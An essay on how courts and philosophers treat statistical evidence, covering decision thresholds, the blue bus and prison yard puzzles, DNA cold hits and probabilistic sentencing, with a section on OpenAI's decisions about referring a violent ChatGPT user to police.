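A decision based on a prediction can turn out badly even if everything the decision-maker said was true. If a judge detains a man because he has a 30% chance of fleeing, the judge may have estimated the risk correctly even if the man would have stayed. But if a court convicts him of theft and someone else turns out to be the thief, the court said something false, however good its evidence was.

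Some predictive decisions concern the past. Nesson (1986), in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, imagines a doctor whose patient may have got cancer from dioxin, a poison in a weedkiller that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. One drug will cure him if dioxin was the cause and kill him if it wasn't. A second drug does the reverse, and without treatment he will die. If the doctor thinks there is a 51% chance that dioxin was the cause, she should give him the first drug, but nobody would read her prescription as a finding that dioxin gave him cancer. Opening an investigation is predictive in the same sense, because the investigator has so far said only that a past event is worth looking into.

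### How high the probability has to be

For predictive decisions, we can calculate a threshold from the harm done by each of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the person will, say, flee. Let C₁ be the harm of acting wrongly, here by detaining someone who would have stayed, and C₂ the harm of wrongly failing to act, here by releasing someone who flees. Suppose for now that correct decisions do no harm.

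If the judge detains him, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C₁. If she releases him, the expected cost is *p*C₂. Detaining him is cheaper when (1 − *p*)C₁ is less than *p*C₂, which means that she should act when

*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If acting wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as with the two drugs, it is 0.5. The ratios in the table are invented.

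| Decision | C₁ : C₂ | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test a patient with chest pain at once, in case it is a heart attack | 1 : 50 | about 2% |
| Open an investigation into an essay | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Refuse bail in case the accused commits a violent crime | 1 : 10 | about 9% |
| Refuse bail in case the accused misses a hearing | 2 : 1 | about 67% |

A judge who used a threshold of 9% would jail some people even though only about one in eleven of them would have hurt anybody. Anyone who finds this intolerable thinks that months in jail harm an innocent person more than is assumed in the table. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows what someone who defends a given threshold must believe about the harms involved.

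Correct decisions usually do some harm too. Detention takes months from a dangerous man's life as well as from a harmless one's. If detention always does harm *D* and the crime it would prevent does harm *H*, the judge should detain when *pH* is greater than *D*, so the threshold is *D*/*H*. If the crime is ten times as harmful as the detention, the threshold is 10%. The original formula gives the same answer if C₁ and C₂ stand for how much *more* harm the wrong decision does than the right one.

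The harm done by an unnecessary test or investigation also depends on circumstances. Testing a hospital patient who turns out to have indigestion does little harm on a quiet night, but on a busy one it may delay care for someone having a heart attack, so the threshold for testing should be higher. The low threshold for investigating an essay makes sense when the investigation is a short conversation. If the student has to wait six months under suspicion before she can graduate, the university needs a much better reason to begin.

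### When a company reads violence in a conversation

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* reports that about a dozen employees debated the case and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The company banned the account but didn't report it. Canadian police say the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

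OpenAI had made two decisions about the same conversations. The ban was attributive because it rested on a finding that the user had broken the company's rules against using ChatGPT to further violence. The decision about whether to call the police was predictive. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also said that a mistaken referral could cause distress, because police would arrive unannounced, and a loss of privacy.

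Those harms are real, but much smaller than a massacre. Someone who thinks missing an attack is a thousand times as bad as a needless police visit should refer a case whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. Requiring signs of imminent planning almost certainly sets a far higher threshold. But each needless visit may do more harm as the number of visits grows. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and if the police visited thousands of harmless users, people with violent thoughts might stop confiding them to chatbots or other people, and officers might stop taking the reports seriously.

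Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. Canada's AI minister then asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

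OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have since risen to at least 25 times their earlier rate. The company used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Even with one, it would be hard to tell how many referrals were justified, because a police visit may prevent the attack that would have shown a referral was justified.

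The probability itself depends on interpretation, because people who fantasise about violence and people who plan it can type the same words. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems may pick up warning signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context. Staff can disagree too. Mint describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

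Each decision has to be judged by what the staff could see at the time, so that outcome doesn't show that the leaders were right, and the killings in Tumbler Ridge don't by themselves show that they were wrong about the other account. On the reported facts, the map and the gun seem enough to pass any threshold that properly accounts for the harm of a school shooting, even if the boy was most likely only fantasising.

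A company may weigh the harm of a missed warning against the harm of a false one differently than the public would. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), and families of the victims have also sued. A harmless user visited by armed police is much less likely to bring a case that costs the company anything. Lawsuits may therefore lead the company to set its threshold for warning the police lower than the harms justify.

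A low threshold is defensible only if everyone treats the referral as a response to a risk. If OpenAI reports people who have a 2% chance of attacking someone, about 98 in 100 of them will attack nobody. Telling an officer that "this man is planning a shooting" presents the company's estimate of a risk as a finding of fact.

### The blue bus

The best-known example of a probability that fails to support a finding is an imaginary lawsuit. In Nesson's version, a bus speeds down the middle of a dark road, and a driver swerves to avoid it and hits a tree. She can't say what colour the bus was, but she can prove that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, and 80% is well above a half. Yet many people, including many judges, think she shouldn't win against the company on this evidence alone.

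The example is based on a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. In 1945 a Massachusetts court held that the injured person couldn't win just by showing that the defendant was the only company with a franchise to run buses in the area, because a private or chartered bus might have been there. Scholars later added the percentages to make the puzzle cleaner.

Schachtman Law's *Probabilism Case Law*, which lists decisions that rejected or limited evidence of this kind, quotes *Day v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1902), in which a Maine court said that quantitative probability "is only the greater chance" and not proof. Knowing beforehand that sixes are unlikely, the court said, is "no evidence whatever" of how a particular throw of dice came out. The court was right that knowing the odds is different from having learned something about the throw, but "no evidence whatever" goes too far, since anyone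 forced to bet on an unseen throw would be foolish to ignore the odds.

In *People v. Risley* (1915), a New York court rejected a probability calculation in a criminal trial. It reasoned that the prosecution had to establish whether something had happened, not the probability of a future event. Haack drew a similar distinction a century later.

Under *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co.* (1940), a court can't find that an undescribed new car was coloured just because coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models. A claim is proved only if the evidence produces "actual belief in its truth" in the minds of those who decide, although some doubt may remain.

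Later courts have applied similar reasoning to figures close to those of the blue bus. In 1969 a federal appeals court refused to hold a company liable for a tyre merely because it supplied 75% to 80% of tyres of that kind, and said that such a verdict "would at best be a guess". In 1978 a court in the District of Columbia admitted that verdicts based on statistics would be right more often than not, but did not think that was enough to justify them.

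The list is one-sided because it leaves out cases where statistical evidence succeeded. Chiao notes that courts rely on the estimated frequency of DNA profiles to convict people, and sometimes rely on statistics to award victims compensation when it is clear that someone is liable but not who. Apart from DNA, Chiao finds no clear practice in how courts treat statistical evidence.

Refusing statistics does not always protect the accused, either. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented an analysis in which killers of white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence than killers of black victims. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that even if the analysis was sound, he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him in particular.

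### A statement about the evidence or about the event

Nesson tries to explain why the driver should lose. Legal rules have the form "given that such and such happened, these results follow", so a court must conclude what happened before it can apply one. In an ordinary accident case, witnesses contradict each other, the jury decides whom to believe, and the public can take its verdict as an account of the event. In the blue bus case, we can conclude from the evidence that a blue bus *probably* hit the driver and still be unwilling to say that a blue bus hit her. The 80% is about all the buses on the road, so if it were enough for her to win, it would be enough for every other victim of an unidentified bus there.

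On this view, a verdict has to be acceptable as a statement about what happened, and a high probability is only one thing that can make it acceptable. Nesson says that "probable" in law suggests wisdom and approval rather than "favorable betting odds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* also reports doubts that the law's standard definitions of relevant evidence ever used "probable" in a mathematical sense.

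Nesson's test can also be more lenient. The article is mainly about John Lilley, an American serviceman who handled leaking drums of the weedkiller Agent Orange and died of leukaemia. The judge dismissed the claim because no accepted study of veterans had linked the chemical to such illnesses. Nesson thought a jury should have been allowed to hear from a doctor who had studied Lilley's exposure, symptoms and medical history. A verdict for Lilley could have been a believable account of what happened to one man, even though statisticians could not yet prove that dioxin, a contaminant in Agent Orange, causes cancer in people.

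Nesson concedes in a footnote that at some point a high probability is enough on its own. A 55% chance that the bus was blue is a problem, but a 95% chance might not be. If he is right, a bare percentage can support a statement about the event, and the Maine court was wrong to say that it is no evidence at all. The concession also makes it harder for the accused student to object that 93% is only a number. She would have to argue that a finding of dishonesty needs a higher probability, or that the same number should count for less when it is used to accuse someone than when it is used to shift the cost of a broken car between parties.

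Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, thinks that refusing to act on such numbers protects only appearances. If unidentified buses cause 100 accidents on the driver's road, and blue buses cause 80 of them, courts that always find against the company will be wrong 20 times. Always finding for the company would make them wrong 80 times, and each time someone with a rightful claim would get nothing. Shaviro argues that when errors against either side are equally bad, justice seems to require a verdict for the driver.

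The same reasoning leads to a higher threshold for criminal trials. Under the formula for predictive decisions, someone who considers a false conviction 19 times as regrettable as a false acquittal should require 95% certainty. Yet people are less troubled by an eyewitness who leaves the jury 96% sure than by a statistic that does the same, such as the fact that 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard killed a guard. The only difference Shaviro finds is that the statistic's risk of error is explicit. Shaviro rejects five moral arguments for treating the two differently and attributes the reluctance to rely on statistics to "squeamishness rather than coherent morality".

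Parts of Nesson's article support this diagnosis. It compares two cases in which the plaintiff's account is 70% likely to be true, one about a car crash and the other about the disputed cause of a cancer. Nesson suspects that a court would hesitate in the cancer case if a definitive study were due in two years, partly because the study might prove the verdict wrong. It is sensible to wait for better evidence, but waiting to spare the court embarrassment does not help the sick plaintiff.

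Shaviro's objection also suggests a test for any institution that makes automated findings. The university could print on each letter that about seven of every 100 students who receive one did nothing wrong. If it would be ashamed to print this, it shouldn't send the letters on that evidence. Nesson would predict that students and employers would soon stop treating letters with this notice as statements of fact, and they would be right to stop. This suggests that Nesson has described how findings work, even if Shaviro is right that their authority depends partly on hiding doubt.

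Neither of them settles whether the statistic and the eyewitness differ in any way besides how obvious the risk of error is. Philosophers have proposed several other differences, including whether the evidence would have changed if the accused had been innocent.

### Believing and accepting

The Massachusetts judges asked for actual belief, but a tribunal can't choose what it believes. L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true whenever the question comes up. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a certain context. Unlike belief, acceptance is a choice, and others can hold us responsible for it.

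A person can have either attitude without the other. A juror who has read in a newspaper about a confession that the judge excluded may be unable to stop believing that the defendant is guilty, but she can still refuse to use the confession as a premise and vote to acquit. A tutor may feel sure that a student he dislikes cheated and yet, on the disciplinary panel, accept that she didn't, because the evidence falls short. Cohen held that a verdict should express what the jury accepts.

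This helps explain what goes wrong when a score becomes a finding. A detector probably doesn't believe anything, but that doesn't much matter, because it is the university that accepts that the student cheated. Its staff will then use that as a premise when they fail her, withdraw her scholarship or write a reference. A score of 0.93 may give them a good reason to accept that she cheated, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

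Accepting a claim as fact also discards information about how likely it is to be true. Suppose that the panel is 90% sure that a machine wrote the essay and, separately, 90% sure that anyone who submitted such an essay on that course knew the rule. If it accepts both and reasons from them as facts, it will conclude that she knowingly broke the rule. If it keeps the probabilities instead, and the two doubts are independent, it will find that the chance that both premises are true is only 81%. A third independent premise that was also 90% likely would lower the chance that all of them are true to 73%.

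Taken literally, the requirement of actual belief would rule out a finding that nobody had considered, such as one in a letter that software sends whenever a score passes 0.90. Cohen's account arguably allows such a finding, because acceptance is a policy and a university can adopt policies in advance. But the committee that approved the 0.90 rule accepted only that students who scored above 0.90 would be treated as having cheated. It had never heard of this student, so it can hardly have accepted that she cheated.

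### Punishment in proportion to the evidence

When an institution has only a probability, letting the consequences vary with that probability might seem more honest. Courts already do something like this with money. When a patient can't tell which manufacturer made the drug that injured her, some courts have let her recover a share from every company that might have made it. On the driver's road, this method would make the Blue Bus Company pay 80% of each victim's loss, and no court would have to decide which bus hit whom. Over 100 equally costly accidents, the company would pay the full cost of 80, which is the number its buses caused.

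Several legal scholars want to do the same with prison sentences. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and any remaining doubt officially has no effect on the sentence. If courts could measure guilt exactly and set the threshold for conviction at 91%, a defendant at 90% would go free, while another at 92%, charged with the same crime, might get ten years. Under *probabilistic sentencing*, the sentence would instead rise with the strength of the evidence. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) list advantages seen by its supporters, including stronger deterrence and more equal treatment of similar cases.

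One objection, based on retribution, is that the guilty deserve their full punishment and the innocent deserve none, so a sentence shortened because of doubt about guilt is wrong in either case. The legal scholar Talia Fisher replies that retribution can't justify the present threshold of proof either, since courts will punish some innocent people and free some guilty ones under any threshold. A second objection, which Fisher considers strong, is that the state would gain the power to imprison people it can't prove guilty.

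Siegel and Strulovici answer the second objection with a more cautious scheme. The court still imprisons nobody it would acquit today, but it divides the people it convicts into two groups by the strength of the evidence and gives shorter sentences to those with weaker evidence against them. They prove that a court can always improve on the best system with a single guilty verdict in this way, without making any defendant more likely to be convicted or any sentence longer.

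An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 convicted people all get the same sentence. The evidence is strong against 50 of them, one of whom is innocent, and weaker against the other 50, five of whom are innocent. If that sentence is the best possible single sentence, shortening it by a month for everyone would bring no net gain, so the benefit to the six innocent people must equal the loss from punishing the 94 guilty people less. Sparing an innocent person a month in prison is therefore worth about 16 times as much as keeping a guilty person there for that month. Taking a month off only the weaker group's sentences helps five of the six innocent people but shortens the sentences of only 45 guilty people, so the benefit is well above the loss.

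This scheme keeps the attributive decision and adds a calculation to it. The court still finds that each of the 100 committed the crime, but gives some of them shorter sentences because it isn't quite sure. A judge who passes a lighter sentence because of a lingering doubt does much the same without admitting it, though critics may still find the scheme incoherent. In the more radical version, a man who is 40% likely to be guilty serves four years instead of ten, and the court never finds that he committed the crime. The decision isn't predictive either, because he is imprisoned for resembling a guilty man and not to prevent anything he might do.

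The bus company's case differs from the prisoner's because money can pass from one party to another without anyone being blamed. A university can also scale some consequences without blaming anyone, for example by giving a short oral examination to every student whose essay scores above 0.50 and a longer one to those above 0.90. It can't sensibly give a student 93% of the penalty for cheating, because by imposing the penalty it tells her, and anyone who later sees it, that she cheated.

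Siegel and Strulovici also consider dividing acquittals so that the verdict shows how much doubt remains. Scottish courts long had two verdicts of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven", until the Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish the second. Neither led to prison, but "not proven" suggested that the accused had probably done it. A university that marked the student's file "suspected, not established" would be reporting its evidence accurately, but the student would have to explain the mark to every employer who saw it, with no finding that she could disprove.

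## Why a high probability may not be enough

Suppose the university knew that 93 of every 100 students on a course had cheated, but nothing about what the accused student had done. The probability that she cheated would still be 93%, but most people would think it unfair to write on her record that she did.

Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, invented a starker example. In Harvard's *Prison Yard*, a version for law students, 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with one guard. A witness too far away to tell them apart sees the guard trip and knock himself out. The prisoners argue, and one of them hides in a shed. The other 24 kill the guard, and the hidden man then rejoins them. A prosecutor charges one of the 25. The probability that he is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96%, yet few people would convict him on this evidence.

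The problem then adds a second witness, prisoner 2, who testifies that he was the one who hid. If that is true, prisoner 1 is guilty. Nesson expected courts to let a jury decide a case like this, although prisoner 2 has an obvious reason to lie. If half of the attackers would tell the same lie, his testimony raises the probability of prisoner 1's guilt only from 96% to about 96.2%.

Courts may also accept a case in which guilt is less probable. Suppose there were only two prisoners in the yard, one of whom killed the guard, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten picks out prisoner 1. The probability that he is guilty is 90%, but a jury might well convict him. The puzzle is that the following four claims all seem plausible but can't all be true:

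1. A court should convict whenever the evidence makes guilt probable enough, whatever kind of evidence it is.
2. A probability of 90% can be enough, since courts convict on eyewitness testimony that is no better than that.
3. The evidence from the yard makes it 96% probable that prisoner 1 is guilty.
4. A court shouldn't convict prisoner 1 on that evidence alone.

Dropping the second claim and requiring a probability above 96% would free many people whom eyewitnesses have identified. It also wouldn't solve the puzzle, because we can imagine a yard with 1,000 prisoners, only one of whom hid.

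L. Jonathan Cohen attacked the idea that we can measure guilt by the odds a sensible person would accept, which underlies the third claim. In a 1977 passage reprinted in Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)*, he argued that people can sensibly bet only on things they can later find out, such as the result of a horse race, whereas a juror usually has nearly all the evidence there will ever be. But the 96% doesn't depend on anybody's bets, because if the court convicted all 25 men, exactly one verdict would be wrong.

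Most philosophers who think prisoner 1 should go free therefore reject the first claim. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the reluctance to rely on such figures, known as the Wells effect after the psychologist Gary Wells, is well documented. But people can be reluctant for bad reasons, so anyone who rejects the first claim has to explain what difference between the count and the eyewitness justifies treating them differently.

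### A causal link with the deed

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that the missing element is causation. In one example, Tice and Simonson each try to kill Summers, unaware of each other's plans. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell who fired it. Both men are guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson thinks we should hesitate to convict Tice of murder solely on the evidence that he fired 95% of the pellets.

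For Thomson, evidence is individualised if it has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is meant to prove. She illustrates three such connections with an accident caused by a recklessly driven taxi that may have belonged to the Red Cab company. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why she says so. If the company's party for its drivers that evening had become a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

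On this view, causation matters because a correct verdict without it is just luck. Suppose Alfred tells Bert to throw away his five lottery tickets, saying he knows they will lose, when all Alfred knows is that there are 100 tickets. Even if Bert's tickets lose, Alfred was not entitled to say he knew. Jurors who say "guilty" cause someone to be punished, so Thomson thinks they need a fact that ensures what they say is true, which she calls a guarantee.

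Statistics can meet this test. If an employer's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), which Chiao discusses, female employees showed that the company had disproportionately few women in management, but local managers made the decisions about pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let 1.5 million women sue together, partly because the figures didn't show that any particular woman had suffered discrimination. On Thomson's account, the figures would be evidence for each woman's claim only if a common cause explained both the figures and her own treatment.

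In the yard example, the witness's count seems to have no suitable connection with prisoner 1's guilt. Critics whom Chiao cites object that it does, because each attacker added to the total. If prisoner 1 attacked the guard, the witness would have counted only 23 attackers without him. Thomson could reply that the connection must involve something that distinguishes the accused from the other suspects, as the color red distinguishes one company's cabs.

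Thomson has more difficulty explaining why a guarantee is worth having. Jurors can't be certain that they have one. If a witness is right nine times out of ten, jurors can be only 90% sure that the prisoner's deed caused her testimony. It isn't obvious why that is better than being 96% sure that he is guilty. Thomson admits that it is "a very hard question to answer" why individualised evidence makes us less reluctant to convict.

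### Whether the belief would change if he were innocent

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) replace the causal link with *counterfactual sensitivity*. A belief is counterfactually sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Statisticians also use "sensitivity" to mean the detection rate, which is an unrelated concept.

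Someone who holds one of millions of lottery tickets, and hasn't seen the result, may be sure that she has lost. Her belief isn't sensitive, because she would be just as sure if she had won. If she instead believes it because she read the winning number in a newspaper, her belief is sensitive, even if the chance of a misprint is the same as the chance of her ticket winning.

If prisoner 1 had been the one who hid in the shed, the distant witness would have reported the same events, and we would still think him 96% likely to be guilty. Our belief in his guilt is therefore not sensitive. If instead a nearby witness says she saw him hit the guard, our belief is sensitive, because she most probably wouldn't have said so if he had been hiding.

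Ross objects that this condition is too strict, because a false belief can never be sensitive. A court might rely on an excellent investigation and several honest witnesses who are all mistaken. It would be reasonable to convict, but the belief in guilt would not be sensitive. Defenders of the condition can ask instead whether a *method* tends to produce sensitive beliefs, but they must then say how strong the tendency must be and what counts as the same method.

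Enoch and colleagues accept a more basic objection. If sensitivity doesn't make verdicts more accurate, a court that insists on it may have to free more killers to satisfy a theory of knowledge. They call this kind of insistence "knowledge fetishism". In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they repeat that sensitivity alone doesn't justify any conclusion about what the law of evidence should be. Their case against bare statistics depends instead on what the rules of evidence encourage people to do.

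### The incentive to obey the law

Suppose a prisoner in the yard is deciding whether to join the attack. If courts rely on a witness who is right nine times out of ten, he has a 90% chance of conviction if he joins and a 10% chance if he hides, so the law gives him a strong reason to hide. But if courts convict based only on how many prisoners joined, and he can see that nearly everyone else is joining, he will be convicted whatever he does, and the law gives him no reason to hide.

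Sensitive evidence would have been different had the accused behaved differently, so relying on it gives people a reason to behave well. On this argument, sensitivity is useful but need not be valuable in itself.

Chiao replies that its importance depends on facts that vary from case to case. People may not know how courts use evidence, or may not expect to end up in court. Most people also have moral and social reasons not to kill a guard. Ross doubts that the head of a bus company would run the company differently because a court might one day rely on its market share.

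Statistical evidence might even encourage caution. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, cite the argument that people who know they might be accused have an extra reason to avoid risky situations. A football supporter can stay away from a crowd that is turning violent, though a prisoner in a locked yard can't.

The incentive argument also applies only to things people can choose. It can explain why a university shouldn't punish a student for her classmates' cheating. It can't explain what would be wrong with recording an employee as depressed on the grounds that most of her colleagues are, because nobody is trying to deter her from being depressed. If that record is unfair to her, it must be for some other reason.

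### Errors that call for an explanation

Suppose we later learn that prisoner 1 was the one who hid. His innocence would need no further explanation, since one of the prisoners had to be innocent. But if a witness had said she saw him hit the guard, we would want to know why her statement was false, perhaps because the light was poor or she was lying.

The philosopher Martin Smith bases a theory of proof on this difference. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. In the yard, a witness who saw prisoner 1 gives normic support to the claim that he is guilty, but the count does not. Unlike sensitivity, normic support allows a court to be justified and still wrong. If several honest witnesses all identify the wrong man, their evidence still supports the verdict, because so many mistakes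 would need explaining.

Ross objects that whether an error needs explaining may depend on who is asking. A psychologist who knows how often frightened people misidentify strangers may not be surprised by another mistake. Courts might one day present eyewitness evidence as an estimated error rate, which would make it much like the count. A defender of Smith could answer that common errors still have causes, just as investigators can ask what caused a particular car crash even though crashes happen every day.

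Even so, the theory can favour the less accurate evidence. Allen and Smiciklas complain that it treats evidence with a known risk of error as worse than testimony with a higher but vaguer risk. If errors with an interesting explanation were also more common, Prisoner 1 would gain little from knowing that an error in his case would have one.

### Knowing that he did it

A simpler proposal is that a court shouldn't declare someone guilty unless it knows that he is. Sarah Moss defends a version of this in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). On her view, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, which are the ways of being wrong that one ought to take seriously. She adds a moral rule that when we judge someone, we should consider the possibility that they are an exception to what is true of most people like them.

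In the prison yard example, one relevant alternative is that prisoner 1 is the man who hid. The count doesn't rule this out, but a witness who saw prisoner 1 hit the guard would, unless the court has a particular reason to doubt her.

Nobody can know something false, so the knowledge standard is as strict as sensitivity. Every court that convicts an innocent person violates it, however good the evidence was. *Norms of criminal conviction* argues that knowledge isn't sufficient either, because a juror's knowledge of the defendant's guilt may depend on evidence that the law excludes.

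The outcome also depends on which alternatives are relevant. If the court must consider that prisoner 1 may be an exception among prisoners, why needn't it always consider that this witness may be an exception among witnesses? Moss's moral rule gives an answer, since it is unfair to the prisoner to assume that he is like the others. Chiao replies that this principle is more controversial than the intuition it is supposed to explain.

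### A match in a DNA database

Police sometimes find a suspect by comparing DNA from an old crime with a database. If nothing else connects him with the crime, the match is called a cold hit. An expert tells the court how rare the DNA profile is, so the evidence against the suspect is a statistic.

One in ten million is the chance that a random, unrelated person would match, but Ross describes it as the chance that the DNA isn't the suspect's. If any of 60 million people might have left the sample, we should expect about six others to match by coincidence. Without other evidence, the chance that it came from this suspect is only about one in seven.

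Modern DNA profiles can be much rarer. Chiao cites an FBI threshold of one in 280 billion for naming someone as the source of a sample. For a profile that rare, the chance that any other American would match by coincidence is about one in 850. That figure doesn't include the chance that a relative matches, that a laboratory mixed up the samples or that the suspect left his DNA innocently.

Some courts have accepted this kind of evidence as enough. Allen and Smiciklas cite a 2013 Maryland decision that a rational juror could convict on the DNA testimony, and a 2017 Irish Supreme Court judgment that upheld a conviction although DNA was the only evidence of identity. Other jurisdictions do not allow this.

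A cold hit differs from the yard case more than it first appears. If the suspect left the sample, that caused the match, as Thomson requires. If someone else had left it, the profile would almost certainly have been different, so the belief that it came from the suspect appears to be sensitive, although Ross thinks a sensitivity requirement would arguably exclude cold hits. Smith, however, holds that a cold hit doesn't provide normic support, presumably because a chance match needs no special explanation. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if Smith is right about this, virtually no other evidence used at trial provides it either.

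Ross also adds DNA evidence to the prison yard example. Here, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and escape in one direction, while the innocent man escapes in another. Police recapture one prisoner, whose DNA matches the main profile on a knife used in the killing. The odds against a chance match are ten million to one, and only 100 people could have been there. Ross thinks it far-fetched to say that a court shouldn't convict this prisoner. If that evidence is purely statistical, then statistical evidence can sometimes be enough to convict.

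### What refusing statistics does to victims

The prison yard example draws our sympathy to the one innocent prisoner. Ross also asks us to consider the people who lose when a court refuses to act. In one of Ross's cases, a bus injures a pedestrian, who can no longer work. Only one company runs a regular service on the road, and cameras show that one in 10,000 of the buses passing through the area is privately owned. Ross feels no reluctance about making the company pay.

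Workers made ill by asbestos have faced this problem. Many had worked for several employers, each of whom had failed to protect them. Nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so under the usual test of causation every employer could have escaped liability. Courts in the United Kingdom instead allowed claims based on how much each employer had exposed the worker to the risk.

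Ross defends this on the principle that when negligence has harmed someone and nobody can tell whose negligence it was, it is reasonable to divide responsibility among those who took similar risks with similar standards of care. An employer who happened not to cause the disease was just as careless as the one who did.

The principle doesn't justify convicting prisoner 1, because one of the prisoners had refused to take part, whereas the employers had all done something wrong. Tice and Simonson are more like the employers, since both tried to kill. It might be fair to make both support the dead man's family but convict neither of murder.

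Ross treats criminal cases differently from claims for money because a conviction expresses moral blame. The community should be able to believe that the person did it, and a bare statistic often gives people only an estimate. But Ross allows that very strong DNA evidence may produce full belief, and thinks whether a high probability is enough depends on the case. A university's finding of dishonesty also expresses blame, so on this argument it is closer to a conviction than to a claim for money.

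### Judging the method across many cases

Chiao's defence of statistics starts from the idea that we always have some reason to want accurate verdicts. Sensitivity concerns only what would happen if this prisoner were innocent. Chiao thinks it is at least as reasonable to ask how well a method finds the truth across many cases. A method that isn't sensitive in prisoner 1's case might still produce fewer wrong verdicts overall.

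The usual way to assess a method like this is to plot its detection rate against its false positive rate on a graph called a receiver operating curve. (One minus specificity is the false positive rate, though Chiao's text has it as the false negative rate.) Convicting everyone in the yard gives a detection rate of 100%, because it catches all 24 killers, but also a false positive rate of 100%, because it convicts the only innocent man.

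Chiao replies that the result depends on whom we count. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners attacked the guard and another 9,900 people live in the town outside. If we begin by suspecting everyone, the rule "guilty if in the yard" clears all the townspeople and has a false positive rate of about 0.01%. But Chiao concedes that clearing people whom nobody suspected doesn't make a rule acceptable, so the townspeople are irrelevant if we already know that the attackers were in the yard.

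The court would do better with evidence that distinguished between the prisoners. Suppose it tried all 25 men in Nesson's yard and could follow the testimony of a witness who is right about each man nine times out of ten. The table gives the average results.

| Policy | Guilty convicted | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Innocent acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict everyone | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
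| Acquit everyone | 0 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the witness | 21.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Following the witness produces 2.5 wrong verdicts on average, compared with one if everyone is convicted. But following the witness also reduces the expected number of innocent people convicted from one to 0.1. Anyone who thinks a false conviction is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false acquittal should therefore prefer to follow the witness, whatever theory of knowledge they hold.

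But if there is no such witness, the same reasoning may favour convicting everyone. Someone who thinks a false conviction is 19 times as bad as a false acquittal would prefer one false conviction to 24 false acquittals. Many people will find this intolerable, since the court would know it was imprisoning an innocent man. Chiao replies that a man who spends years in prison by mistake is no less wronged if an eyewitness made the mistake.

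### Whether real trials resemble the yard

Allen and Smiciklas find no general aversion to statistics in American law, so they think much of this debate tries to explain something that doesn't exist. In mail fraud cases, for example, prosecutors have to prove that someone used the mail. Appeal courts have upheld convictions where the only proof was a company's usual practice, even when a witness conceded that the company might not always have followed it. Courts do reject unreliable evidence, and many of the old cases that scholars quote involved poor evidence.

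In *Statistical Evidence*, Enoch and Fisher (2013) see a general preference for individual evidence but agree that court decisions conflict. In one Michigan case, the court presumed that Hertz owned a yellow truck with the Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), which they also cite, the Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that a man's heroin had been smuggled into the country, since more than 98% of heroin had been.

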